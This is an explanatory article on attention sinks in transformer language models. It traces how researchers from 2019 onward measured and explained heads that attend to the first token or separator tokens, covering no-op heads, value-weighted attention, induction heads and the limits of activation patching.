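# Attention sinks: how a visible anomaly in language models came to be explained

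## What an attention sink is and what explaining one requires

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many of a language model's attention heads even though its content is of little use to them. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models, that carry information from one token, or piece of text, to another. In most trained models, they give much of their attention to the first token of the text, and sometimes to a full stop or a line break, rather than to more informative words. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ran a typical prompt through Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, and found that almost 80% of the attention went to a marker that only indicates the start of a text.

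*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "attention sink" four years after other researchers had first described the pattern. The definition in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, emphasizes that a sink attracts far more attention than its meaning or its contribution to the task would justify. A name that many heads attend to because the next word depends on it is not a sink, even though it receives high attention.

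### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In many models, the first token, at position zero, is a special beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS). In other models, it is simply the first token of the text.

The model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative. It also means that a component does nothing to a token exactly when it adds the zero vector.

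The model alternates between MLP layers, which process each token separately, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads in all.

For every token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three short vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much attention the one pays to the other. The value is what the head copies. For token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors:

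$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The first expression is a score, which is high when the query and key are long and point the same way. The second is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The third uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, $o_i$. Another learned matrix maps $o_i$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

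The sums run only over positions up to $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from looking ahead when it predicts the next word. It also makes the first token unusual, because every later token can attend to it but it can attend only to itself.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that in these formulas, queries and keys determine where a head reads, while values determine what it copies. Because different matrices produce them, a head can put nearly all its attention weight on a token and copy almost nothing from it.

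One further operation matters for how models build sinks. Before a layer reads a token's vector, layer normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. Llama models use a simple version, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write, leaving out a learned scale, as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates in the residual stream. Take $D = 4096$ and a vector with one coordinate at 1,000 and all the others around 1. After normalization the large coordinate stands at about 64 and the others at about 0.06. The next layer therefore reads almost nothing from that token except the one extreme coordinate, and two tokens that share the extreme coordinate look nearly identical to it, however different the words behind them.

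### The stripe in the attention map

The weights $A_{ij}$ of one head form a square grid, the attention map, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. Brighter cells mean larger weights. The causal mask leaves the upper right half empty, and every row sums to one. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a bright diagonal, and one that attends to particular words produces scattered bright cells. A sink appears as a bright vertical stripe because the weight falls in the same column, usually the leftmost, whatever the attending token is.

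Xiao and colleagues averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the first two layers, recent tokens got more attention. From the third layer on, the first token dominated the attention scores across heads.

Researchers have measured the stripe in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured how often the first token receives the most attention. In GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, it did so for 76% of all pairs of a head and an attending token, and it received 52% of all attention. In Llama models, it received the most attention up to 98% of the time. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, instead measured the share of a model's heads that have a sink at the first token, meaning that the token's average attention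 weight exceeds 0.3. On texts of 64 tokens, the share was 99% for LLaMA3-8B and 77% for GPT2-XL. Heads with average weights of 0.31 and 0.99 count the same, so this metric shows how widespread sinks are but gives little information about how extreme they are.

A plain average has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a layer where the sink is much stronger. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied a 15-billion-parameter model whose first token took 46.7% of the attention averaged over all layers, but 83% in one layer. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) cite both figures in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. They call the average "sink mass" and report the worst layer next to it so that the average doesn't hide it.

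All of these measure $A$, but a head's output also depends on the value vectors, which attention maps don't show. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for the other tokens. The token with the brightest column in the map can therefore be one of the smallest contributors to the head's output.

### How a head does nothing

Suppose a head has a narrow job that the current token doesn't call for. Adding the zero vector would do no harm, but softmax makes this difficult because the weights sum to one whatever the scores are. If 1,000 tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.1%, and the head adds the average of their 1,000 value vectors. Lowering every score to −20 changes nothing, since the factor $e^{-20}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*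 (2026) states the general rule that subtracting the same constant from all scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. In the blog post *Attention Is Off By One* (2023), the programmer Evan Miller complained that transformer heads form "a deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed".

Now put one more token in front of the 1,000, with score $s$ and a value vector close to zero. Weight that goes to this token has almost no effect on the output. What still gets through is the share left for the ordinary tokens:

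$$\text{share of ordinary tokens} = \frac{1000}{e^{s} + 1000}$$

| Score $s$ of the first token | Weight on the first token | Weight left for the 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| 11.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 13.8 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If the first token has a score of 8 and a thousand other tokens each have a score of 0, the first token gets $e^8$, or about 2,981, times the weight of any other token, but the others together still get a quarter of the total. Reducing their share to 1% requires $e^s$ to reach 99,000, which takes a score of about 11.5. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to the required score. The required score also rises with the length of the text. With 100,000 other tokens, a first token with a score of 11.5 gets only half the weight, and reducing the others' share to 1% takes a score of about 16.1. Bondarenko,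 Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) point out in *Quantizable Transformers* that softmax gives a weight of exactly zero only if the gap between two scores is infinite.

The same arrangement still lets the head attend to a relevant token. If we add one with a score of 15 to the example and keep the first token at 11.5, the relevant token takes 97% of the weight and the first token about 3%. If the relevant token also scored 11.5, the two would share the weight almost equally. The sink's score therefore acts as a threshold that a relevant token must exceed before the head writes much.

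Barbero and colleagues examined a real head that behaves this way, in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to BOS. In the example they plotted, the value vector was longest at the apostrophe and shortest at BOS, so the head changes the residual stream a great deal when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to BOS.

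*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one simple task, a head cannot avoid a sink by having the ordinary value vectors cancel in the average or by making them all tiny. In this task, the model must output zero at every position except one, where a trigger token appears, and there it must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding BOS. Suppose a one-layer model keeps a fair amount of weight on ordinary tokens at the positions where it should output zero. To keep its error small, it must shrink those tokens' value vectors to almost nothing. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the correct output depends on those tokens. Two texts that differ in one shrunken token would then produce nearly the same output, although the correct answers differ. So a model with a small enough error must put almost all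 its weight on BOS at every position without a trigger.

Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on BOS at those positions. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets each negative score to zero independently of the others. The sink in the softmax model therefore comes from the requirement that weights sum to one. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. The task is also synthetic, and the models have only attention layers. Still, the result shows that a sink can be more than a by-product of training.

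### Five questions

Someone who asks why a model attends to its first token may be asking any of these:

- What does the sink do for the head?
- Why do heads need one?
- Why does it sit at the first token, or at punctuation?
- Which weights build it?
- What breaks without it?

The worked example suggests that a sink gives the head a no-op, a way of adding almost nothing to a token's representation. For any particular head, this is a guess until someone has measured the value vector at the sink and the size of the head's output. Su and colleagues review studies in which the little that heads do copy from a sink is nearly the same for every attending token and every text. On that evidence, other researchers describe the sink as a constant bias that the model adds to attention's output.

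If heads need a sink because their attention weights must sum to one, then heads with another way to output almost nothing should form no sinks. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training models with a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero, and found no sink. Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their effect on the whole network. Every round of attention mixes tokens' vectors together, and with enough layers and enough text the vectors risk becoming too alike to be useful. Sinks slow this mixing. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, since the sum-to-one rule explains why an inactive head needs an empty token to attend to, and over-mixing explains why it is useful for so many heads to be inactive.

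Neither of them explains where the sink forms. Mathematically, any token could be a sink if its key matched most queries and its value vector were short. Kaul and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues before them, point to the causal mask, which makes the first token the only one visible from every position and so the only one that can serve as a sink for the whole text. That reasoning does not explain sinks at commas and full stops. It also does not apply to models such as BERT, an older Google model without a causal mask, in which every token can attend to every other.

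Explaining which weights build a sink requires tracing the computation through a trained network to find what gives the first token a key that nearly all queries match. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B this key has an unusually small norm, which by itself would lower the attention score. The score is still high because the key points in almost the same direction as other tokens' queries, so the explanation has to identify which layers give it that direction. Sun and colleagues traced the process in several Llama and Qwen models to one or two early MLP layers that write extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token's residual stream. No one could have predicted this from softmax arithmetic, and someone could know every step of the process without knowing what the sink is for.

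In the example, deleting the first token when its score is 11.5 raises the ordinary tokens' share of attention from 1% to 100%. The head then adds a hundred times as much as before, at every position where it should add almost nothing. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens' keys and values from a model's memory (the KV cache), its predictions collapsed. But deleting a sink from a model that has learned to rely on it doesn't test whether a model trained without sinks would work. The gated models of Qiu and colleagues have no sinks and predict text well, so a model can be trained not to need them.

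An answer to any one of the five questions can pass for an explanation of attention sinks, and papers have called each kind of answer an explanation. An engineer who knows what breaks when the first token is dropped can keep it in memory and ship a working product without knowing which weights produce the sink. Su and colleagues sort the literature in a partly similar way, treating softmax as the origin of sinks, chains of extreme values as their numerical mechanism, and the constant bias as their function. Whether one group explained what another had missed depends on which questions each group answered, and when.

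## 2019 and 2020: The pattern is reported, named and filtered out

Most of the researchers who first described the stripe were looking for grammar. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (February 2019) did well on language tasks although nobody had taught them syntax. Attention maps seemed a natural place to look for what the models had learned, because a map shows which words a head connects. A head that regularly connected objects to their verbs would suggest the model had learned that relation from raw text.

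Google trained BERT to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another. BERT's inputs therefore contain a classifier token (CLS) at the start and a separator token (SEP) after each passage. Every token can attend to these markers because BERT has no causal mask. GPT-2 does have one, and in the studies described here its first token was the first word of the sentence.

Jesse Vig, a research scientist, had built a tool that draws attention weights as lines between tokens. *Deconstructing BERT* (Vig, 2019) listed six patterns found with the tool, including heads that attend mostly to CLS or SEP. Vig suggested that this might be a way to pass information about a whole sentence to its individual words. By April, Vig had also found many heads in GPT-2 that put all their attention on the first token. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*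 (Vig, 2019) offered a different guess, that this might be a "null pattern", which appears when the linguistic property that a head captures is absent from the text. Vig based both guesses on a few example sentences.

### BERT's separator token

In June 2019, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues published measurements of the pattern in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They ran 1,000 random Wikipedia segments through the base version of BERT and recorded the attention maps of all 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Each segment held two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to SEP. SEP occurs twice in each segment, so in a 128-token segment it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly. Some heads in the early layers favored CLS instead, and some in the last layers favored full stops and commas. A separately trained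 version of BERT showed a similar pattern, so the pattern was probably not an accident of one training run.

Vig's original explanation was that SEP collects information about its segment, which other heads then read there. Clark and colleagues doubted this. If it were true, heads processing SEP should attend broadly over the segment, but they found that these heads gave more than 90% of their attention to the two SEP tokens. This doesn't quite rule out Vig's explanation, since SEP could in principle pick up information in an early layer and carry it along in the residual stream.

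Clark and colleagues based their own explanation on heads with an identifiable function. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. The head picks the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40% for a baseline that always picks the word two places to the left. Words that aren't nouns have no corresponding verb to find, and they mostly attend to SEP. They speculated that attention to SEP serves as a no-op when a head's function doesn't apply.

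To test this, they measured how much BERT's loss on masked words, $L$, would change with a small change in each attention weight. They reported only the sizes of these gradients, but the formula for a head's output shows what the gradients depend on. Since $o_i$ is the sum of $A_{ij} v_j$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. For attention to SEP, the gradients become very small from layer 5 on, where attention to SEP also becomes high. This would be expected if attending to SEP were a no-op, and it counts against the idea that later tokens read useful information from SEP.

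However, the derivative measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so the weights no longer sum to one. In the running model, any weight that leaves SEP has to go to other tokens. The small gradients therefore show that heads copy little of importance from SEP, but they don't show that heads could work without it. Gradients near zero are compatible with the collapse that Xiao and colleagues later saw when they removed the first tokens from a model's memory.

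### Null attention in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in GPT-2 small, which also has 144 heads. Across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, an average of 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads the average was over 97%. Heads in the first layers gave the first token little attention, and Xiao and colleagues found the same in Llama-2 four years later.

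Vig and Belinkov named this pattern "null attention" and explained it in one sentence, saying that other tokens seemed to focus on the first token by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant. They then excluded it from their analysis as uninformative. Their questions were about language, namely whether attention follows syntactic relations, which heads attend to which parts of speech, and how far back heads look. Their paper and that of Clark and colleagues appeared at the same workshop on interpreting neural networks.

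Filtering made sense for those questions. One of their measures was the share of a head's attention that connects two words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. A head might send 97% of its attention to the first token and the other 3% always to a grammatically related word. It would score about 3% without the filter, and so appear to ignore grammar, but 100% with it. Because the measure adds up attention weights, excluding the first token in effect restricts it to the occasions when the head is active.

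The measure of distance had a similar problem. In a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average length in their data, the first token is on average 13.5 positions back. A head that always attends to it would therefore appear almost as long-range as the most long-range head they found after filtering, which connects repeated phrases at an average distance of 14.2 tokens.

Filtering out attention to the first token left weights that no longer summed to one, which ruled out standard ways of comparing probability distributions. When Vig and Belinkov measured how spread out a head's attention was, they rescaled the remaining weights. They left out any token that gave over 90% of its attention to the first one, because the little that remained would have had too much influence.

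Clark and colleagues also filtered out SEP and CLS, but only in part of their work. When they tested a head for syntax, they took the word that received the most attention as its prediction, ignoring the two tokens, as a footnote explains. This made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. They then built a simple parser from all the attention maps and ordinary word vectors. It correctly identified which word another word depends on grammatically for 77% of words, compared with 58% for a parser that used word vectors and distances but not BERT's attention.

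Other researchers had argued that attention weights often fail to explain a model's predictions. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what information models had learned, so a head that tracks a syntactic relation is a finding even if the model doesn't always use it. Researchers with that aim have little reason to study what a head does when the relation is absent.

### Stripes without linguistic content

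Two months later, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, tested whether the stripes were related to language after all. They took versions of BERT that they had trained further on particular tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, and checked whether this training created stripes at the words that matter for the task. For each head, they added up the attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and the special tokens. The stripes fell almost entirely on CLS and SEP. A few heads attended more to nouns or negation words than before, but the amounts were negligible by comparison. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the stripes generally come from BERT's original training.

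That conclusion is about where the stripes come from, not what they do. The researchers said only that attention to the special tokens matters for reasoning across sentences. They sorted maps into five types, including "vertical" for the stripes, "diagonal" for attention to neighboring words and "heterogeneous" for maps with no fixed structure. They expected to find interpretable linguistic features mainly in the heterogeneous maps, which made up between 32% and 61% of the total depending on the task. About 30% of the roughly 400 maps they labeled by hand were vertical.

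They also found that disabling heads sometimes raised task scores, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head and, on one task, by 3.2 points for the whole first layer. They took this as evidence that BERT has more heads than it needs. But they disabled a head by giving every token the same weight, so the head still produced an output. For a head that usually attends to SEP, this replaces a small output with what may be a much larger one.

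*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) reports applying both methods to BERT-large, a bigger version of the model, on a question-answering test. Setting the attention of all vertical heads to zero lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%. Giving them uniform attention instead left accuracy at over 50%, apparently a much larger loss. This result would be expected if vertical heads usually add almost nothing, since only the first method preserves their usual output.

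Vertical heads may still be useful. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) examined the heads that survived most consistently when researchers pruned BERT. Vertical maps were considerably more common among these heads than among all 144. The two studies used different models and methods, so their findings may conflict. Both could also be right, because a head can show a stripe on most inputs and still do something important on the rest, as the verb-finding head does.

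### Weighing attention by what a head copies

Clark and colleagues had shown that attention to SEP makes little difference, but not how a head can give a token most of its attention and copy almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the reason by measuring the vectors that the weights multiply. Let $W^O$ be the matrix that maps a head's output back to the size of the residual stream. Because matrix multiplication is linear, one can apply it to each value vector before adding them up:

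$$o_i W^O = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f_j, \qquad f_j = v_j W^O$$

Each token $j$ then contributes the vector $A_{ij} f_j$, and its length, $A_{ij}\lVert f_j \rVert$, measures how much the head copies from it. An attention map shows only the first factor. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f_j$ | Length of contribution | Share of summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
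| SEP | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 19% |
| A verb | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Another word | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 12% |

SEP is by far the brightest cell in the attention map, but the verb is the brightest in a map of contributions. Unlike attention weights, contributions don't have to sum to a fixed amount, so a head that does nothing for some token can produce a row with no bright cells. If the vector at SEP is short throughout the text, the whole SEP stripe fades in the map of contributions.

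Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. As in the earlier study, CLS, SEP and punctuation received large shares of the attention, but their contributions were generally small. For SEP, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f_j$ was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where attention was higher. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

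The short contributions support the no-op explanation more strongly than the gradients did. A small gradient can also mean that the model doesn't use what a head writes at that position, whereas a short contribution means that the head writes little. But the measure ignores direction. If many heads copied small vectors from SEP that all pointed the same way, their sum could matter.

Kobayashi and colleagues also looked into what makes $f_j$ short. The vectors that enter a layer typically differ from the average length by only about 12%. The learned matrices that turn them into $f_j$ stretch some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. The differences in the length of $f_j$ therefore come mainly from these matrices, which shrink some tokens' vectors more than others'.

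Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, had already removed the SEP peak by a different method. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 coordinates. When a text has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors must be combinations of others, so many different sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest "effective attention". This removed the peak at SEP in the middle layers and a sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, however, effective attention generally equals ordinary attention. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which circuit researchers later adopted, works at any length and detects short vectors as well as those that cancel out completely.

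Like the first-token filter, both methods gave researchers cleaner maps for their own purposes. For example, Kobayashi and colleagues used theirs to find which German and English words a translation model had matched. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with attention weights to 25.0% with contributions, partly because the model gave heavy attention but short vectors to the token that ends a sentence.

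### Leads on the other questions

By the end of 2020, researchers had a tentative but fairly well-supported answer to what a sink does for a head. The same papers contain scattered remarks that bear on the other questions, but their authors didn't pursue them.

To explain where the sink sits, Clark and colleagues noted that SEP and CLS are always present and never masked, and that full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector's length. But attention weights showed almost no correlation with frequency. Nobody reported a stripe at "the", even though it is more common than any punctuation mark, which also suggests that frequency alone doesn't explain the sink's position. Vig and Belinkov gave no reason why GPT-2's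 default should be the first token.

Vig had begun to explain the mechanism in March 2019 in *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, which compared the queries and keys in one BERT head coordinate by coordinate. The keys of the SEP tokens had large values in a few coordinates and values close to zero in many others, and the queries of other words matched them on those few. This explains the high scores within that head, but not which earlier layers give SEP such a distinctive key.

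Nobody in this group connected the no-op to the rule that attention weights must sum to one, though two of the papers came close. In April 2019, Vig suggested that GPT-2 might benefit from a dedicated null position to receive the attention that otherwise goes to the first token. This was mainly to separate null attention from real attention to the first word, and Vig was unsure whether it would improve the model's performance. Kobayashi and colleagues ended their paper by proposing an attention mechanism that could collect almost no information from the text without relying on SEP. Neither proposal came with an experiment.

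## From 2021: Circuit research treats the first token as a resting position

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to recover the algorithm that a transformer's weights carry out, rather than look for grammar in attention maps as other researchers had. The task resembles turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and researchers call it mechanistic interpretability. Its explanations usually describe circuits, which are sets of model components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. An earlier project had found circuits in vision models, but no comparable project existed for language models.

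The group began with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, most with 12 attention heads per layer. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers with both attention and MLPs. The group mentioned sinks almost in passing, in the description of one kind of head and in a note on how to read the diagrams.

### Induction heads

The group's best-known finding was the induction head, which continues text that has occurred before. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, two heads in different layers then predict "Dursley":

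1. In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's keys are built from this copied information. The query at the second "Mrs" therefore matches the key at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which makes it more likely as the next token.

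Often the current token has not occurred before, so there is nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the head then attends to the first token, a special start marker in their models, and does nothing. Clark and colleagues had proposed the same no-op for BERT, but here it is one branch of an algorithm that also specifies when the head attends to another token instead.

The note on diagrams explained more generally that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a "default or resting position" when no token matches what they look for, and that the value vectors at those tokens are small. The group therefore drew value-weighted attention patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended token. Kobayashi and colleagues had introduced nearly the same measure in 2020, but theirs takes the length after multiplying the value vector by the head's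 output matrix.

In one diagram, the input was a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Almost nothing can match during the first pass, so the induction heads should be at rest for about a third of the input. Value weighting makes the attention from this resting period faint and leaves the matches in the later passes bright. This helps someone studying induction, but it also hides the sink, as the filters of 2019 did.

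By the end of 2021, circuit researchers had explained, briefly but correctly, what a sink does for a head. They gave no figure for how small the value vectors were and didn't test what would happen without the first token.

### What the toy models left out

The small models omitted or simplified three things that matter for asking how a model builds a sink.

The largest omission was the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out partly to study attention in isolation and partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, which they called a major weakness of the work. Sun and colleagues later traced the extreme values behind sinks in Llama and Qwen models to early MLP layers. An attention-only model can still have a sink without these layers, as the induction heads show, probably because the start marker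 has its own learned vector. The key matrix can turn that vector into a key that most queries match, and the value matrix can turn it into a short value vector. Researchers who fully understood sinks in attention-only models might therefore still have learned little about how larger models form them.

The group also set aside biases, the constant vectors that many networks add after multiplying by a matrix. They pointed out that this loses nothing mathematically, since one can always replace the biases with an extra coordinate that equals one at every token. But a constant is just what a sink needs. Suppose the query of token $i$ is $q_i = x_i W^Q + b^Q$, where $x_i$ is the token's normalized vector and $b^Q$ a bias. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, its score with token $j$ is

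$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W^Q)\cdot k_j + b^Q \cdot k_j$$

The last term depends on the attended token $j$ but not on the attending token $i$. If it is large for the first token, every later token attends more to the first token, which appears as a stripe in the attention map. A model without biases can produce the same effect if all its tokens' vectors share a component.

Biases on the keys and values behave differently. A key bias adds the same amount to all the scores in a row, so softmax cancels it. A value bias $b^V$ passes straight into the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one:

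$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j W^V + b^V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W^V + b^V$$

In a model with value biases, a head therefore outputs nothing only if the rest of the sink's value vector cancels the bias.

The third simplification concerned layer normalization. Most of it is a fixed linear operation that can be merged into the neighboring weights. The rest divides each token's vector by its size, and Elhage and colleagues treated this division as a variable rescaling. When a token has a massive activation, an extreme value in one coordinate, the division shrinks the token's ordinary content to almost nothing before the next layer uses it. If the value matrix also ignores the extreme coordinate, the value vector is short and hardly depends on the word.

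A related piece of advice may also have steered researchers away from sinks. The group argued that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no coordinate is special, because one could rotate all the vectors, and all the matrices that read and write them, without changing what the model does. They concluded that it doesn't really make sense to study single coordinates. But a trained transformer can still have special coordinates, even if it doesn't need them. Outlier dimensions are single coordinates with values far larger than the rest, and someone who took the advice would have had no reason to plot them.

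These simplifications suited the group's purpose because it expected larger models to contain some circuits made up mainly of attention heads. Much larger models did contain induction heads.

### The first token in two studies from 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. To find them automatically, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and put a start marker in front. They scored each head by the average attention it gave to the tokens that induction would predict next.

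According to a footnote, some heads that matched earlier text well in real documents got "anomalously low scores" on the random sequences when the start marker was missing. The researchers regretted having left it out of a companion test for copying. This is early evidence of what goes wrong without a sink, from more than a year before Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from a model's memory. But the researchers mention it as a point about test design and don't explain it. The missing sink may not be the only cause. If the models were always trained with a start marker, any text without one would be unfamiliar to them, which could also have lowered the scores.

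First-token attention also appears in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that his team had replaced the attention of individual heads in two-layer models with idealized versions. For the head that attends to the previous token, the idealized version recovered 99% of the difference in loss between removing the head and leaving it intact. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to any exact match recovered about 65%, and allowing for longer matches added another 10%. The team thus treated attention to the first token as part of what the induction head does, although Scherlis gave no figure for a version without it.

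The paper's main experiments removed heads in a way that preserves attention sinks. Olsson and colleagues ran the model normally and recorded all the attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head forced to use its recorded pattern. This isolates the information that a head moves. But if an early head helps give the first token the key that later queries match, removing that head this way would leave every later head attending to the first token as before. The researchers also warned that in models with MLP layers, removing a head might break neurons by shifting their "effective bias", even if the head had no meaningful role. On this view, a head's constant contribution is something to control for rather than explain.

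Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a real language model, GPT-2 small, on a task in ordinary English. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". They found 26 heads, in seven groups, that are mainly responsible for this prediction. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, some use this to steer attention away from "John", and some copy the remaining name to the output.

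In an appendix, the researchers describe one of the weaker heads, head 8 in layer 5. They write that it attends most to the word after the first "John", "after the start token", and that this word gets less than 10% of the attention. So the head attends most to the start token, but the researchers labeled it a "fuzzy" induction head because of the token it attends to second most. Clark and colleagues had treated SEP and CLS the same way.

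### What patching cancels

Wang and colleagues found these heads using a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John and a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. Then they copied one head's output from the second run into the first. If this weakened the model's preference for "Mary", the head had carried information about the names. Their version, path patching, restricts the replacement to particular connections between components.

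Let $a$ be an internal value in the first run, $a'$ the value at the same place in the second run, and $M$ a measure of the model's answer, such as how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John". Patching and deleting then have these effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = M(a') - M(a), \qquad \Delta_{\text{delete}} = M(0) - M(a)$$

If $a' = a$, patching has no effect for any $M$, but deleting can have an arbitrarily large effect.

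In this study, the two values are exactly equal everywhere at position zero. All 15 sentence templates open with a fixed word such as "Then", "When" or "After". Because the first token attends only to itself, nothing later in the sentence can affect its vectors in any layer. Copying its key or value from one run to the other therefore changes nothing. The same would hold for a start marker in front of the sentence.

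The same cancellation affects heads elsewhere in the sentence. Write $A_j$ for the attention that a head gives to token $j$ from some fixed later position, and mark the values from the second run with a prime. The difference between the head's two outputs is

$$o - o' = (A_0 - A'_0)\,v_0 + \sum_{j \ge 1} \left(A_j v_j - A'_j v'_j\right)$$

If the head attends almost entirely to the first token in both runs, the first term is about zero and the sum is small. Patching then attributes almost no effect to the head and none to the token that keeps it inactive.

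Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head puts all its attention on a name and copies it. Its output $c$ is 2 in the first run and −2 in the second. Another head has no function in this sentence. It puts 99% of its attention on the first token, whose value is 0, and 1% on other tokens, whose values average 5. Its output $n$ is therefore 0.05 in both runs. Let $M = 2c - n$. A positive $M$ means that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one.

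| Change to the first run | $c$ | $n$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.05 | 3.95 |
| Copy the name head's output from the second run | −2 | 0.05 | −4.05 |
| Copy the idle head's output from the second run | 2 | 0.05 | 3.95 |
| Copy the first token's key and value from the second run | 2 | 0.05 | 3.95 |
| Delete the first token | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patching correctly identifies the name head as the source of the difference between the runs. It gives the first token a score of zero, even though the model answers incorrectly without that token.

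Patching can detect a head that uses the sink in only one of the two runs. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. If only one prompt has the apostrophe, the head's output differs greatly between the two. But the key and value at BOS are the same in both prompts, so patching attributes the difference to the head and the apostrophe, even though the head attends to the apostrophe only because it scores higher than BOS.

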